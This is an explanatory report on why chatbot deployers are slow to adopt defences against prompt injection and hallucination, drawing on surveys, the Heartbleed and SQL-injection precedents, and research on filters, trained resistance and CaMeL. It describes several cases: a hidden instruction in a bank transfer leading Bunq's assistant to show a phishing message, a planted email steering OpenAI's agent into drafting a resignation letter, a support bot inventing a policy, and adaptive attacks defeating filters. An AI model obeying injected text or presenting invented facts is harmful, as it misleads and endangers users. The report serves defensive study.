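# Why fixes for well-known chatbot failures spread slowly among the firms that deploy them

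## Chatbot deployers and the two failures

A chatbot answers typed questions in ordinary language. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, banks, shops, universities and local governments have put chatbots on their websites and in their apps. They usually pay a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The organisation that offers the chatbot to customers, citizens or staff is the deployer, and the company that trains the model and sells access to it is the model provider. These chatbots can fail through prompt injection, in which an outsider hijacks the chatbot with a piece of text, and hallucination, in which the chatbot presents a false statement as fact. Both failures have been public knowledge for years, but firms keep launching chatbots that have them.

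### A warning and a bank

On 30 August 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, published *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, a blog post by David C, one of its technical directors. The post describes an imaginary bank whose assistant answers customers' questions about their money and takes instructions about it. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with instructions for the model hidden in the reference. When the customer later asks whether she is spending more this month, the model reads the hidden instructions among her transactions and sends her money to the attacker. David C wrote that there were "no surefire mitigations" yet, and advised firms to design such a system so that they could accept the worst thing it had permission to do.

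Less than four months later, on 19 December 2023, the Dutch online bank Bunq launched an assistant called Finn for its 11 million users. Finn could answer questions that required reading a customer's transactions, such as how much she had spent on Amazon that year or which Indian restaurant she had gone to with a friend in London.

On 29 April 2026, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) of the security firm Blue41 described an attack on Finn in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. They sent an account holder €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description field. When she asked Finn for her recent transactions, it showed her a message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. This is phishing, a trick to make people hand over their credentials, and it came from inside the bank's own app and could cite real details of her account. The attack was a controlled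 demonstration, and the damage was smaller than in the 2023 scenario because no money left the account. Bunq then added protections, and the two firms checked together that these worked.

The two posts were published one day short of two years and eight months apart. That gap is little evidence of the flaw's age, because Vissers and Van hamme do not date their tests and Bunq has rebuilt parts of Finn since 2023. Neither post shows whether anyone at Bunq had read the British warning. It seems clear that Bunq had taken some precautions, because Finn already had guardrails, which are separate checks on what goes into or comes out of a model. Vissers and Van hamme show a check of this kind catching a crude attack with high confidence, but an attack that passes for ordinary transaction data is much harder to spot. Bunq is therefore a better example of a firm whose precautions were not enough than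 of one that did nothing.

Blue41 has an interest in that conclusion because it sells monitoring of AI assistants. A later copy of the post, which no longer names the bank, ends by inviting readers to book an introduction. The advice still holds up reasonably well. David C, writing again for the NCSC in December 2025, also told firms in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to limit what the system can do and to beware of any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection.

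Bunq's plans make those limits more important. Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude*, an undated customer story, reports that bunq's team hopes customers will soon be able to tell Finn to move €50 into a savings account and see it done instantly. That would bring Finn much closer to the assistant David C imagined.

### How the two failures differ

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre separates a direct form, in which the attacker types the instructions into the chat, from an indirect form, in which the attacker hides them in a web page, document, email or support ticket that the model will later process. The indirect form doesn't require access to the chatbot. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it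 for interview.

The weakness exists because a model receives one long run of text and predicts how it continues, with no built-in barrier between instructions and the material it is working on. For this reason, David C thinks nobody may ever fully fix the weakness.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) defines hallucination as a false output, such as a made-up citation or a wrong number. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, told customers about a company policy that did not exist, although nobody had attacked the bot. According to PYMNTS, the invented policy spread on Reddit and Hacker News before Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell could explain that customers were free to use the product on several machines.

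The main difference between the failures is that prompt injection needs an adversary and hallucination does not. Some definitions of prompt injection are broader. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, also counts a legitimate user's input if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The difference affects how a deployer can test for each failure. A firm can put a thousand ordinary customer questions to its chatbot, count the false answers and get a fair idea of how often customers will see one. It would learn almost nothing about prompt injection from the same test, because an attacker keeps deliberately rewording his input until something works, and may need to succeed only once.

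Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* covers OWASP's list of August 2026, in which practitioners put prompt injection first. Misinformation, the category that includes hallucination, came seventh. If the ranking had used only recorded incidents, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten and misinformation would have been near the top. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the low count could also mean that few attackers have tried it yet, or that victims do not notice.

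### One question and its route

When a customer asks an online shoe shop's chatbot, "Can I return boots I have worn once?", where the question goes depends on the product the shop uses. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues examined 17 chatbot plugins, add-ons that let website owners install a chatbot without programming one, in *When AI Meets the Web* (2025). With the seven plugins made for WordPress, a popular system for building websites, the shop's own server sends the question directly to the model provider, and the shop pays the provider's bill. The other ten are commercial services, where the question goes first to the plugin company, which deals with the model provider and charges the shop a fee. Such intermediaries are called platform vendors, and they also include the makers of chatbot builders and cloud services.

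Software from the vendor or the shop assembles the model's input. The input begins with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, such as to answer only questions about the shop, be polite, and send complaints to a human. This is the protection the shop controls most directly. It can limit what the chatbot will discuss and tell it to admit when it has no answer, but it is only text, and the model can fail to follow it.

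Most of the plugins send each message as a separate web request, so something has to store the earlier messages and supply them again each time. Some plugins keep them on a server or with the model provider. Others leave them in the visitor's browser, which sends them back with each new message, and the visitor can alter them there. The vendor can prevent this by storing the history itself or by checking that it comes back unchanged, but a shop owner who installed the plugin in an afternoon is unlikely to know that the history can be forged.

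Each message also carries a role, a label for its source. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, roles determine whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's own messages outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. Quoted text and output from other programs have no authority. (OpenAI reserves the label "system" for its own messages and labels a deployer's standing instructions "developer". Kaya and colleagues, like many programmers, use "system" for the deployer's instructions.) Model providers train their models to respect such a ranking, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy. This training is the provider's main protection against injection, but OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the document. It also works only if messages are labeled correctly, which is up to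 the vendor or deployer rather than the provider.

The model still lacks the shop's rules on worn boots. Retrieval can supply them by fetching relevant documents and adding them to the model's input, so that the model answers from them. Many plugins do this by crawling the shop's website in advance, cutting the pages into pieces and selecting the pieces that best match the question. If none of those pieces contains the returns policy, the model may produce a plausible thirty-day rule that the shop never adopted. The shop can guard against this by keeping a clear, current returns page, which no vendor or model provider can write for it.

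But the crawler may also pick up the customer reviews on those pages, and anyone can write a review. A defence against one failure can therefore make the other more likely. OWASP recommends grounding answers in authoritative sources as a defence against misinformation, but each new source is also a place where a stranger might leave instructions. The shop can choose which pages the crawler reads. The vendor can keep reviews out, or at least label whatever it retrieves as text without authority. If a review reaches the model provider under the wrong label, the model has little basis for distinguishing it from the shop's own policy.

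If the customer adds an order number, the chatbot may use a tool, which is a program the model can call for a particular task, such as looking up an order or booking a courier. The model writes a request, the program runs, its output is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again. The harm an injection can do depends on which tools the chatbot has. A hijacked chatbot that can only talk may mislead the customer, while one that can issue refunds may issue them to the wrong person. The deployer chooses which tools to connect, and the vendor can build in limits that apply whatever the model writes, such as a cap on refunds or a requirement that a human approve them.

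Finally, the answer travels back along the same route, where any of the three companies can add a guardrail that blocks, for instance, links to unfamiliar sites or requests for passwords. They can also keep logs. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything that enters and leaves the model, because an attacker will probably need several tries.

Bunq's chain is shorter. The bank describes Finn as its own technology, so it does much of a platform vendor's work itself. But it has used outside models from the start. The Next Web's *Meet Finn* (2023) named OpenAI and Meta as the suppliers at launch. According to Anthropic, Bunq later built a router that switches between models and providers, and needed only days to add Claude. Blue41 does not name the model behind the version of Finn it attacked. Most of the remedies it discussed with Bunq would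 work with any model: withholding transaction text that a question does not require, keeping data separate from instructions, restricting outgoing links, and watching for odd answers.

### What a fix needs in order to spread

Diffusion is the spread of a practice through a population of firms, measured by the share that have adopted it over time. The closest precedent is SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web page runs as a command on the site's database. According to David C, the attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and it is now rare because a decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults. SQL injection has a complete technical fix, but that fix still took years to reach most websites. Slow diffusion alone is therefore weak evidence that chatbot deployers are unusually careless.

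The number of websites with chatbots is growing fast, which makes it harder to raise the share that is protected. Kaya and colleagues found the 17 plugins they studied on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025. If half the August sites, about 5,200, had some protection and 2,000 more had it by April, the number of protected sites would have risen by well over a third, but the protected share would have fallen from 50% to 41%. A fix that owners must install one by one has to spread faster than the number of sites grows, unless it is switched on by default so that new sites start out protected.

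For a fix to take hold at a particular deployer, four conditions have to be met:

- someone at the firm hears of it;
- the firm is able to apply it;
- the firm gains from applying it;
- somebody there is in charge of it.

Firms that deploy chatbots don't automatically hear of the problem. David C reports that many security professionals with web experience misunderstand prompt injection because they think it is similar to SQL injection. They would presumably choose the wrong fix, and a shop owner who has never heard of either attack is even less likely to find the right one.

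Firms that deploy chatbots vary widely in technical ability. Bunq has machine-learning engineers and its own benchmarks. By contrast, when Kaya and colleagues visited 200 randomly chosen sites from their list, they found a visible chatbot on 162, and 37 of those chatbots did not work, 13 of them because the site had used up its OpenAI quota. They suggest that many website developers lack the expertise or resources to keep a chatbot running. A firm in that position will not redesign how its chatbot handles retrieved text.

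A deployer sees the benefits of its chatbot every day. Anthropic says that Bunq handles over 80% of its support tickets automatically. The benefit of a protection against injection is an attack that does not happen, and so few injections have been recorded that a manager could honestly conclude that the money is better spent elsewhere. Protection against hallucination should be easier to justify, since chatbots give false answers even without an attacker, but somebody has to notice that the answers are false.

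Having someone in charge matters more for a partial fix than for a complete one. David C wants the people who own the risk to understand that some of it will remain whatever they buy, and that they will have to manage it through design, building and daily operation. Attackers change their wording, the firm connects new tools, and the model provider replaces the model. If nobody is responsible for the chatbot after launch, nobody will update its protections to keep up with these changes.

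## How far known mitigations have spread

It is hard to check whether firms are slow to protect their chatbots, because no survey counts every kind of mitigation. A mitigation is any measure that makes a failure rarer or less harmful, even if it doesn't remove the cause. Examples include a filter bought from a security company, a cap on refunds, a sentence in the system prompt, and a decision never to connect the chatbot to customer accounts. The main surveys cover security, mostly in general terms, and none covers what firms do about hallucination, so their figures are at best evidence about prompt injection.

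### What UK firms reported in late 2025

The best sample comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), part of a yearly series run by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) with the Home Office. The polling company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. It chose the businesses at random and weighted their answers by size, sector and region to match UK businesses as a whole. It excluded sole traders, public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, and firms with no IT or online presence. Random sampling matters because about four in five UK businesses with staff have fewer than ten employees, and surveys of IT professionals hardly reach these small firms.

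Ipsos asked about AI for the first time in this round. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Another 45% thought AI was not relevant to them. Adoption was higher in bigger firms, at 39% of medium businesses (50 to 249 employees) and 45% of large ones.

Ipsos then asked the 31% who were using, adopting or considering AI whether they had cyber security practices or processes to manage its risks. Only 24% had any, 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to. Charities gave similar answers. DSIT's report splits AI use by firm size but doesn't split the practices that way or specify what they are. Large firms may well be ahead, as they are on most other security measures in the survey.

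About a third of the firms behind the 24% did not have any AI yet. Firms with practices in place were 24% of 31%, or about 7.4% of all businesses, while AI users were 21%. If every firm with practices was already using AI, about 35% of users had them, which is the most the figures allow. The true share is probably lower, since some firms will have written a policy before they started using AI. The 24% also has a sampling error of roughly four points either way, judging by the sample sizes in DSIT's technical report.

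It is also unclear what the answers meant. A firm could presumably say "yes" because it had a rule against pasting customer records into ChatGPT, although that does nothing for a chatbot on the firm's website. One small utilities or production business told the interviewers that its only AI was a "very restricted" chatbot on its website. Restricting a chatbot is a real mitigation, quite possibly the best one open to a small firm, but a respondent might say "no" because they don't think of it as a cyber security practice.

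An earlier survey for the same department looks more encouraging. IFF Research, in *DSIT* (2025), reported that nearly half of respondents had no security practices specific to AI, so up to about half had some. All respondents either used AI or planned to, and about two-thirds already used it, almost exactly the same proportion as in the group Ipsos asked. The mix of users and planners therefore can't explain why Ipsos's later figure is so much lower. But the two companies drew different samples, and Ipsos's question was new, so the difference doesn't show that British firms dropped their protections between the surveys.

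### Bigger organisations and bought filters

Larger organisations seem to be moving faster. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed 804 respondents in 92 countries about their organisations. The share with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 one. In the later survey, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% did so only once, and roughly a third had no process.

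The World Economic Forum's respondents come from a very different population from DSIT's. The Forum counts organisations with 1,000 employees or fewer as "small employers", a group that would include many firms DSIT calls large. The questions also differ. A firm carries out an assessment before it decides on protections, and a manager could then accept the risk and change nothing. So the 64% probably overstates mitigation, even among organisations of this kind.

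A third, more specific figure comes from a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, and people tend to read too much into it. In late 2025 VentureBeat surveyed 100 technical decision-makers at companies ranging from start-ups to those with more than 10,000 employees. According to its article *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*, 34.7% said their organisation had "purchased and implemented dedicated solutions for prompt filtering and abuse detection". Some people presumably skipped the question, since exactly 100 answers can't produce that percentage; 34 out of 98 would fit. Even if the sample were random, which the article does not claim, the margin of error would be about nine points either way.

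The other 65.3% either said no or couldn't confirm what their organisation had. VentureBeat counts both groups when it writes that nearly two-thirds of organisations running AI systems operate without dedicated protections. That doesn't follow, because respondents who couldn't confirm may work at firms that have them.

Even a firm that has definitely not bought a filter may have other protection. Its engineers may have built their own filter, or its model provider may have trained the model to resist instructions in retrieved text. The firm may also have followed the advice David C gave for the NCSC and kept the chatbot away from anything valuable. A shop whose chatbot only gives opening hours has little reason to buy a filter, and it would count among the 65.3%. Buying a filter also doesn't guarantee protection, since Blue41 successfully attacked Bunq's assistant even though it had guardrails.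 The survey is reasonable evidence that most of these organisations had not bought a filter, but VentureBeat concedes that it cannot tell from its data why.

### Attacking the applications directly

Researchers can also test how far mitigations have spread by attacking deployed applications. In 2023 Yi Liu and colleagues built HouYi, a tool that composes prompt injection attacks and adjusts them according to how the target responds. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, they reported that 31 of the 36 commercial applications they tested were susceptible. Ten of the vendors confirmed the findings.

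That result is dated, and it came from 36 applications that ran on 2023 models and were not chosen at random. Nobody seems to have retested them. Later tests have examined different problems. Kaya and colleagues, for instance, found that chat histories could be forged, which is a fault in the software around the model. OpenAI trained an automated attacker against its own browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas. According to VentureBeat, the attacker found methods that OpenAI's human testers and outside reports had missed. In one case, a planted email led the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then released a newly trained model with stronger safeguards around it.

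OpenAI has far more resources for defence than an ordinary deployer, and a determined search still got through. The simple count that Liu and colleagues used is therefore less informative now. With enough effort, an attacker may find a way into almost any application, so nearly all of them would fail a test of whether at least one attack works. It would be more useful to know how often attacks succeed, how much work they take and what the attacker gets, but there are no comparable figures for a broad sample of deployed chatbots.

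### Slow compared with what?

Knowing that the share of firms using a fix is 24% or 64% is little help in judging how fast it is spreading without a figure from a second date. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off for a long time. From a single survey that finds 24% adoption, we can't tell whether the steep rise is just beginning or adoption has already leveled off.

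The speed at which a fix spreads is easier to see from the share of organisations still unprotected. The half-life is the time that share takes to fall by half. With a constant half-life of one month, a share of 80% falls to 40% after one month, 20% after two and 10% after three. In practice, the half-life usually lengthens because the most attentive organisations act first.

The fix for Heartbleed, an ordinary software flaw, is an example of one that spread quickly. Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a program library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, and it let outsiders read private data from a server's memory. OpenSSL's developers disclosed the bug and released a corrected version on 7 April 2014. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues then scanned the internet repeatedly to see which servers were still vulnerable, as reported in *The Matter of Heartbleed*. They could only estimate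 how many were vulnerable at the start, because many sites had acted before the first scan. The half-lives below are calculated from their figures.

| Period in 2014 | Sites scanned | Share vulnerable | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 April | Encrypted sites among the million most popular | From 24–55% to 11.5% | One to two days |
| 9 April to 4 June | The same group | From 11.5% to 3.1% | About a month |
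| 23 April to 4 June | All public encrypted web servers | From 2.6% to 1.9% | About three months |

The last row covers a wider set of servers than the others, but patching nearly stopped in both groups after the first two or three weeks. The remaining operators had not necessarily refused to patch. When Durumeric and colleagues emailed a random half of the operators they could reach, 39.5% of those had begun patching eight days later, against 26.8% of the half not yet contacted. The vulnerable share also fell suddenly at times. In a single day in late April, it dropped from 4.6% to 2.6% of all servers, mainly because a few hosting companies fixed many machines at once.

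Chatbot deployers are very slow by this standard, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. The NCSC published its warning about prompt injection two years before Ipsos began its interviews, and most firms with an interest in AI still had no practices in place. But Heartbleed had a complete fix, and an outsider could check with one harmless message whether a server had it. Every affected server was also exposed on the day Heartbleed was announced, whereas a firm that launched its first chatbot in November 2025 had had only a few weeks to protect it when Ipsos called.

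Protecting a chatbot looks much more like the less famous half of the Heartbleed clean-up, replacing certificates, than like updating OpenSSL. The update closed the hole, but a thief might already have copied a site's private key, the secret with which it proves its identity to visitors. Security experts therefore advised operators to create a new key and replace the certificate that goes with it. This took extra work, the danger was uncertain, and visitors would see no difference. Durumeric and colleagues found that 73% of the servers still vulnerable on 9 April had the update within a month. Only 10% of the vulnerable popular sites replaced their certificates in that time, and 14% of those kept the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection. Some of the most careful operators had probably done both jobs before the first scan, so these figures slightly understate how well operators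 responded.

Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, is much older and better understood than chatbots. Yet in DSIT's own survey, only 47% of UK businesses required it anywhere, up from 40% a year earlier. At that rate, the share without it would take more than five years to halve. Only 30% of businesses had carried out any cyber security risk assessment in the past year. By comparison, 24% for AI practices looks fairly normal for British business.

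The share of World Economic Forum respondents without an assessment process fell from 63% to 36% in about a year, a half-life of around 15 months. If every UK firm that told Ipsos it planned to act within 12 months does so, the share without AI practices will fall from 76% to 38%, a half-life of one year. That assumption is optimistic, since plans slip and new users of AI keep joining the group. The next edition of the survey could test it.

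The evidence supports a weaker version of the usual claim that fixes spread slowly. Most smaller firms had not acted by late 2025. The spread is very slow compared with that of an emergency patch, but not obviously slow compared with that of other security habits, and the first step has spread quickly among large organisations.

### Following the same firms

Another weakness of all these chatbot surveys is that none of them returned to the same firms. As the UK government's technical report on a separate survey explains, some organisations start a practice from one year to the next while others stop, and a yearly snapshot shows only the net result.

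DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) re-interviews medium and large businesses and charities with incomes above £1 million. It recorded whether each organisation followed at least one of three recognised security standards, and found gains of 31% between the first and second interviews but losses of 20%, which offset much of the progress. Firms could easily lose chatbot protections faster, because they can do so without deciding to, for example when a contractor rebuilds the website.

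The survey cannot show whether they do. None of the twelve questions it tracks over time is about AI, and just over half of the 1,292 organisations interviewed twice gave those interviews in 2021 and 2022, when few firms had a language model to secure. It is also hard to keep such a group together, as another 2,138 organisations dropped out after one interview. DSIT now says it ran the series "up until 2025", which suggests that the series has ended.

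No published study appears to have tracked the protections used by the same group of chatbot deployers over time. Kaya and colleagues counted websites with chatbot plugins on two dates, but that count doesn't show which protections the sites had. A proper study would return to the same chatbots every few months, repeat the old attacks, try new ones, and ask each deployer what had changed. Without such a study, nobody can tell whether Bunq, which added protections after an outsider showed it a working attack, is typical or unusually responsive.

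## Why prompt injection has no complete fix

### The fix for SQL injection

Suppose a website looks up a customer's balance by adding whatever name the visitor types to the end of a database command. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives a query like this as its example of one vulnerable to SQL injection. The database receives one string and treats all of it as code. If the visitor types a name, a quotation mark and a condition that is always true, the quotation mark ends the name early and the condition becomes part of the command. The database may then return every customer's balance.

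With a parameterised query, the developer first writes the whole command, with a question mark where the name will go. The website supplies the name separately, and the database treats it only as a value. If a visitor tries the same attack, the database looks for a customer whose name is that exact string, including the quotation mark, and finds no match. Rewording the attack doesn't help, because the database never treats the contents of that slot as code.

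With this method, a question mark can't stand in for the name of a table or column, so developers have to check those names against a list of permitted values. OWASP also advises giving each database account only the access it needs, to limit the damage if an attack succeeds. But for ordinary queries the fix is complete, and a developer can confirm it is in place by reading the code.

The technique still spread slowly. According to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cyber security agency CISA and the FBI, the popular database MySQL has offered it since 2004. Yet SQL injection was on a 2023 list of the most stubborn software weaknesses, and the alert followed a campaign that used it against a file-transfer product and affected thousands of organisations. David C's view that the flaw is now rare concerns websites, while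 the alert covers commercial software in general, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

### Why a model has no such slot

A developer cannot supply the command to a language model in a separate step before the data. Both arrive in a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads and predicts. Role labels are also tokens in that sequence, so they separate commands from data only as far as the model has learned to follow them.

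Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much a model relies on labels to identify the source of a passage. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which label surrounded a passage. Every passage appeared under every label, so the probes could only learn the effect of the label. The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. Under the correct labels, the probes gave that reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning. The figure was 83% without any labels and 85% when the whole conversation was labeled as the user's words. The model, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, was evidently going by how the text sounded.

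This also helped predict which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion about roles to 70% where they found the most.

Better training might make models give more weight to labels, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that training alone can't guarantee that a model will separate commands from other text. If a model decides what counts as a command from the text it reads, an attacker can keep searching for text that the model will mistake for one. The argument doesn't apply if a trusted component outside the model tracks where each piece of text came from.

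*ASIDE* (2025) describes an attempt to separate instructions from data inside the model. Each token gets a different numerical representation depending on which of the two it arrives as, and an outsider can't change that representation. This looks promising, but the model would still have to learn to ignore commands in text marked as data, and somebody would have to label the text correctly beforehand. A shop that rents access to a model also can't use this method, because it requires changing the model itself.

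David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them for him. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but may never be able to fix a language model, so David C tells firms to limit what the model can do. If a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks its use may be a bad one for a language model.

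### Stricter prompts

The easiest mitigation is a stricter system prompt. The deployer can tell the model to treat retrieved text only as information, put markers around that text (spotlighting), or repeat the user's request after it (sandwiching). Whoever assembles the model's input can make these changes in an afternoon. They stop many attacks that are already in circulation.

Defences against prompt injection do badly against an attacker who adapts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users coax a model into breaking its maker's rules. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, spotlighting and sandwiching. A program that kept rewriting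 its attacks in response to the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

### Filters

A filter on the model's input is usually a smaller model that classifies incoming text as harmless or as an attack. Any company in the chain can add one without changing the main model. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. They allowed themselves plenty of computing power and could see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't see.

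An attacker with far fewer resources can still get past some filters. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each attack over just six rounds, with feedback only on whether its attempts had worked. When the PIGuard filter protected GPT-4o-mini, an older model, this raised the attacks' success rate from 0% to 28%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter, the rate reached only 4.6%, so a filter's protection depends partly on the model behind it. PIGuard and another filter also removed so much harmless text that the assistant could no longer complete a quarter to a half of its normal tasks.

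These filters look for text that resembles an instruction, but an attacker may not need to give one. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of attacks that planted false data instead of commands. Meta's filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, detected none of the 108 examples. On a shoe shop's website, such an attack might be a customer review that misstates the returns period. The review would look just like the material the chatbot is supposed to read.

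Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers. That seems right, since many attackers presumably won't bother to adapt.

An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026), from the security company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, reports a test that strongly favours this approach. The researchers put three secrets, including a login token, into a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker and the target both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. In each of up to 500 rounds, the attacker made ten attempts, studied the replies and improved its best attempts. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations.

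| Defence | Round of the first near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Input filter (fixed patterns and a model) | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Marks around the user's text | 84 |
| System prompt described as top priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter in application code | None in 500 |
| All of these defences together | None in 500 |
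| All except the output filter | None in 500, but minor leaks |

Most of these defences looked respectable after 25 rounds, so a short test would have misled a buyer.

The output filter's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because the filter blocks any reply that contains wording from the system prompt, and the scoring program counts a leak only when it finds such wording. A secret that the model paraphrased or encoded would get past both, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. They also report 15,000 attacks on the filter across six runs of 5,000 each, although that would make 30,000.

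The paper gives too little attention to the last row of the table. Without the output filter, the combined defences let through 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks. The worst scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret scores 0.30, so by the paper's own measure no secret got out. Swept AI sells testing of AI systems, and the paper recommends restricting sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until tools like Swept AI's have verified the safeguards.

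Secrets are also unusually easy for an output filter to protect, because the firm knows exactly which strings to block. (It would do better to keep passwords out of the prompt altogether, as Deep and colleagues advise.) Bunq had no list of strings that would have caught the phishing message its assistant showed a customer. The result does support the narrower rule that ordinary code can reliably stop anything a firm can define in advance, such as a link to a site outside the firm's own list or a refund above €50.

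### Trained resistance

Model providers train their models to follow the instruction hierarchy, so deployers benefit without doing anything. This training can work very well against familiar attacks. In the tests with planted data, ordinary injected commands succeeded only 0.2% of the time without an added defence, but false data succeeded 49.1% of the time.

Resistance to familiar attacks doesn't always carry over to new ones. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of those that Nasr and colleagues adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed to generalise. Attack success rates vary widely between current models, but no deployer can confirm by inspecting a model that its training has worked.

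Some requests give even a well-trained model little basis for deciding which instructions to follow. Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much the action depended on outside text. "Change my address to" followed by an address specifies the action fully, while a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets whoever can edit the list choose the actions. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time on the most precise requests and 87.5% of the time on the vaguest.

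### Narrower permissions and human approval

A deployer can also accept that someone will hijack the model, and limit the damage by giving the model fewer tools and read-only access, setting caps, and requiring human approval. Even where a platform vendor builds these controls, the deployer has to choose the settings because it knows how much loss it can bear.

David C passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, a shop's chatbot that has just read a stranger's review could do only what a stranger could do on the website. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author expected it to "massively limit" what agents can do.

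Human approval is weaker than a fixed limit because people stop reading what they approve. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, describe this "click-fatigue" among programmers, who may approve a batch of actions that includes a harmful command. An employee who approves three refunds a day may well be more careful than a programmer facing a stream of requests, so the finding may not apply to customer service.

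Limiting a hijacked chatbot's permissions also does little to control what it tells people. A cap on payments, for instance, wouldn't have stopped the phishing message in Bunq's app.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The most ambitious designs divide the work between two models so that the one choosing actions never sees untrusted text. The best-known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection".

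Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates one defense with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder. A privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. Hidden instructions in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it never receives them.

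An attacker could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from. The interpreter treats the address as untrusted because it came from an email. Before sending anything, it checks a policy, such as "send only to trusted recipients", and it can ask the user to approve an unfamiliar address.

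This is the nearest thing to a parameterised query for language models. But when its designers ask whether they have solved prompt injection, they answer "No", partly because somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

It can also cost a great deal of ordinary usefulness. Several later teams ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks that testers can add:

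- *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 30% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, against 64% with no defence, and that no attack succeeded.
- *SecureClaw* (2026) gives a similar result, with 29 of the 97 tasks completed and none of 629 attacks successful.
- Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, used the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49 of the 97. Of the 48 failures, 22 were tasks for which the model had written an inadequate program, and CaMeL's policies blocked most of the rest.

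*AgentSys* and *SecureClaw* each present a competing system, so their figures call for some caution. But Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences and, on four of the five models they tried, caused the largest drop in completed tasks. Two other designs that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. However, some adapted attacks got past Progent, and several of the researchers who ran this comparison also built ROPE.

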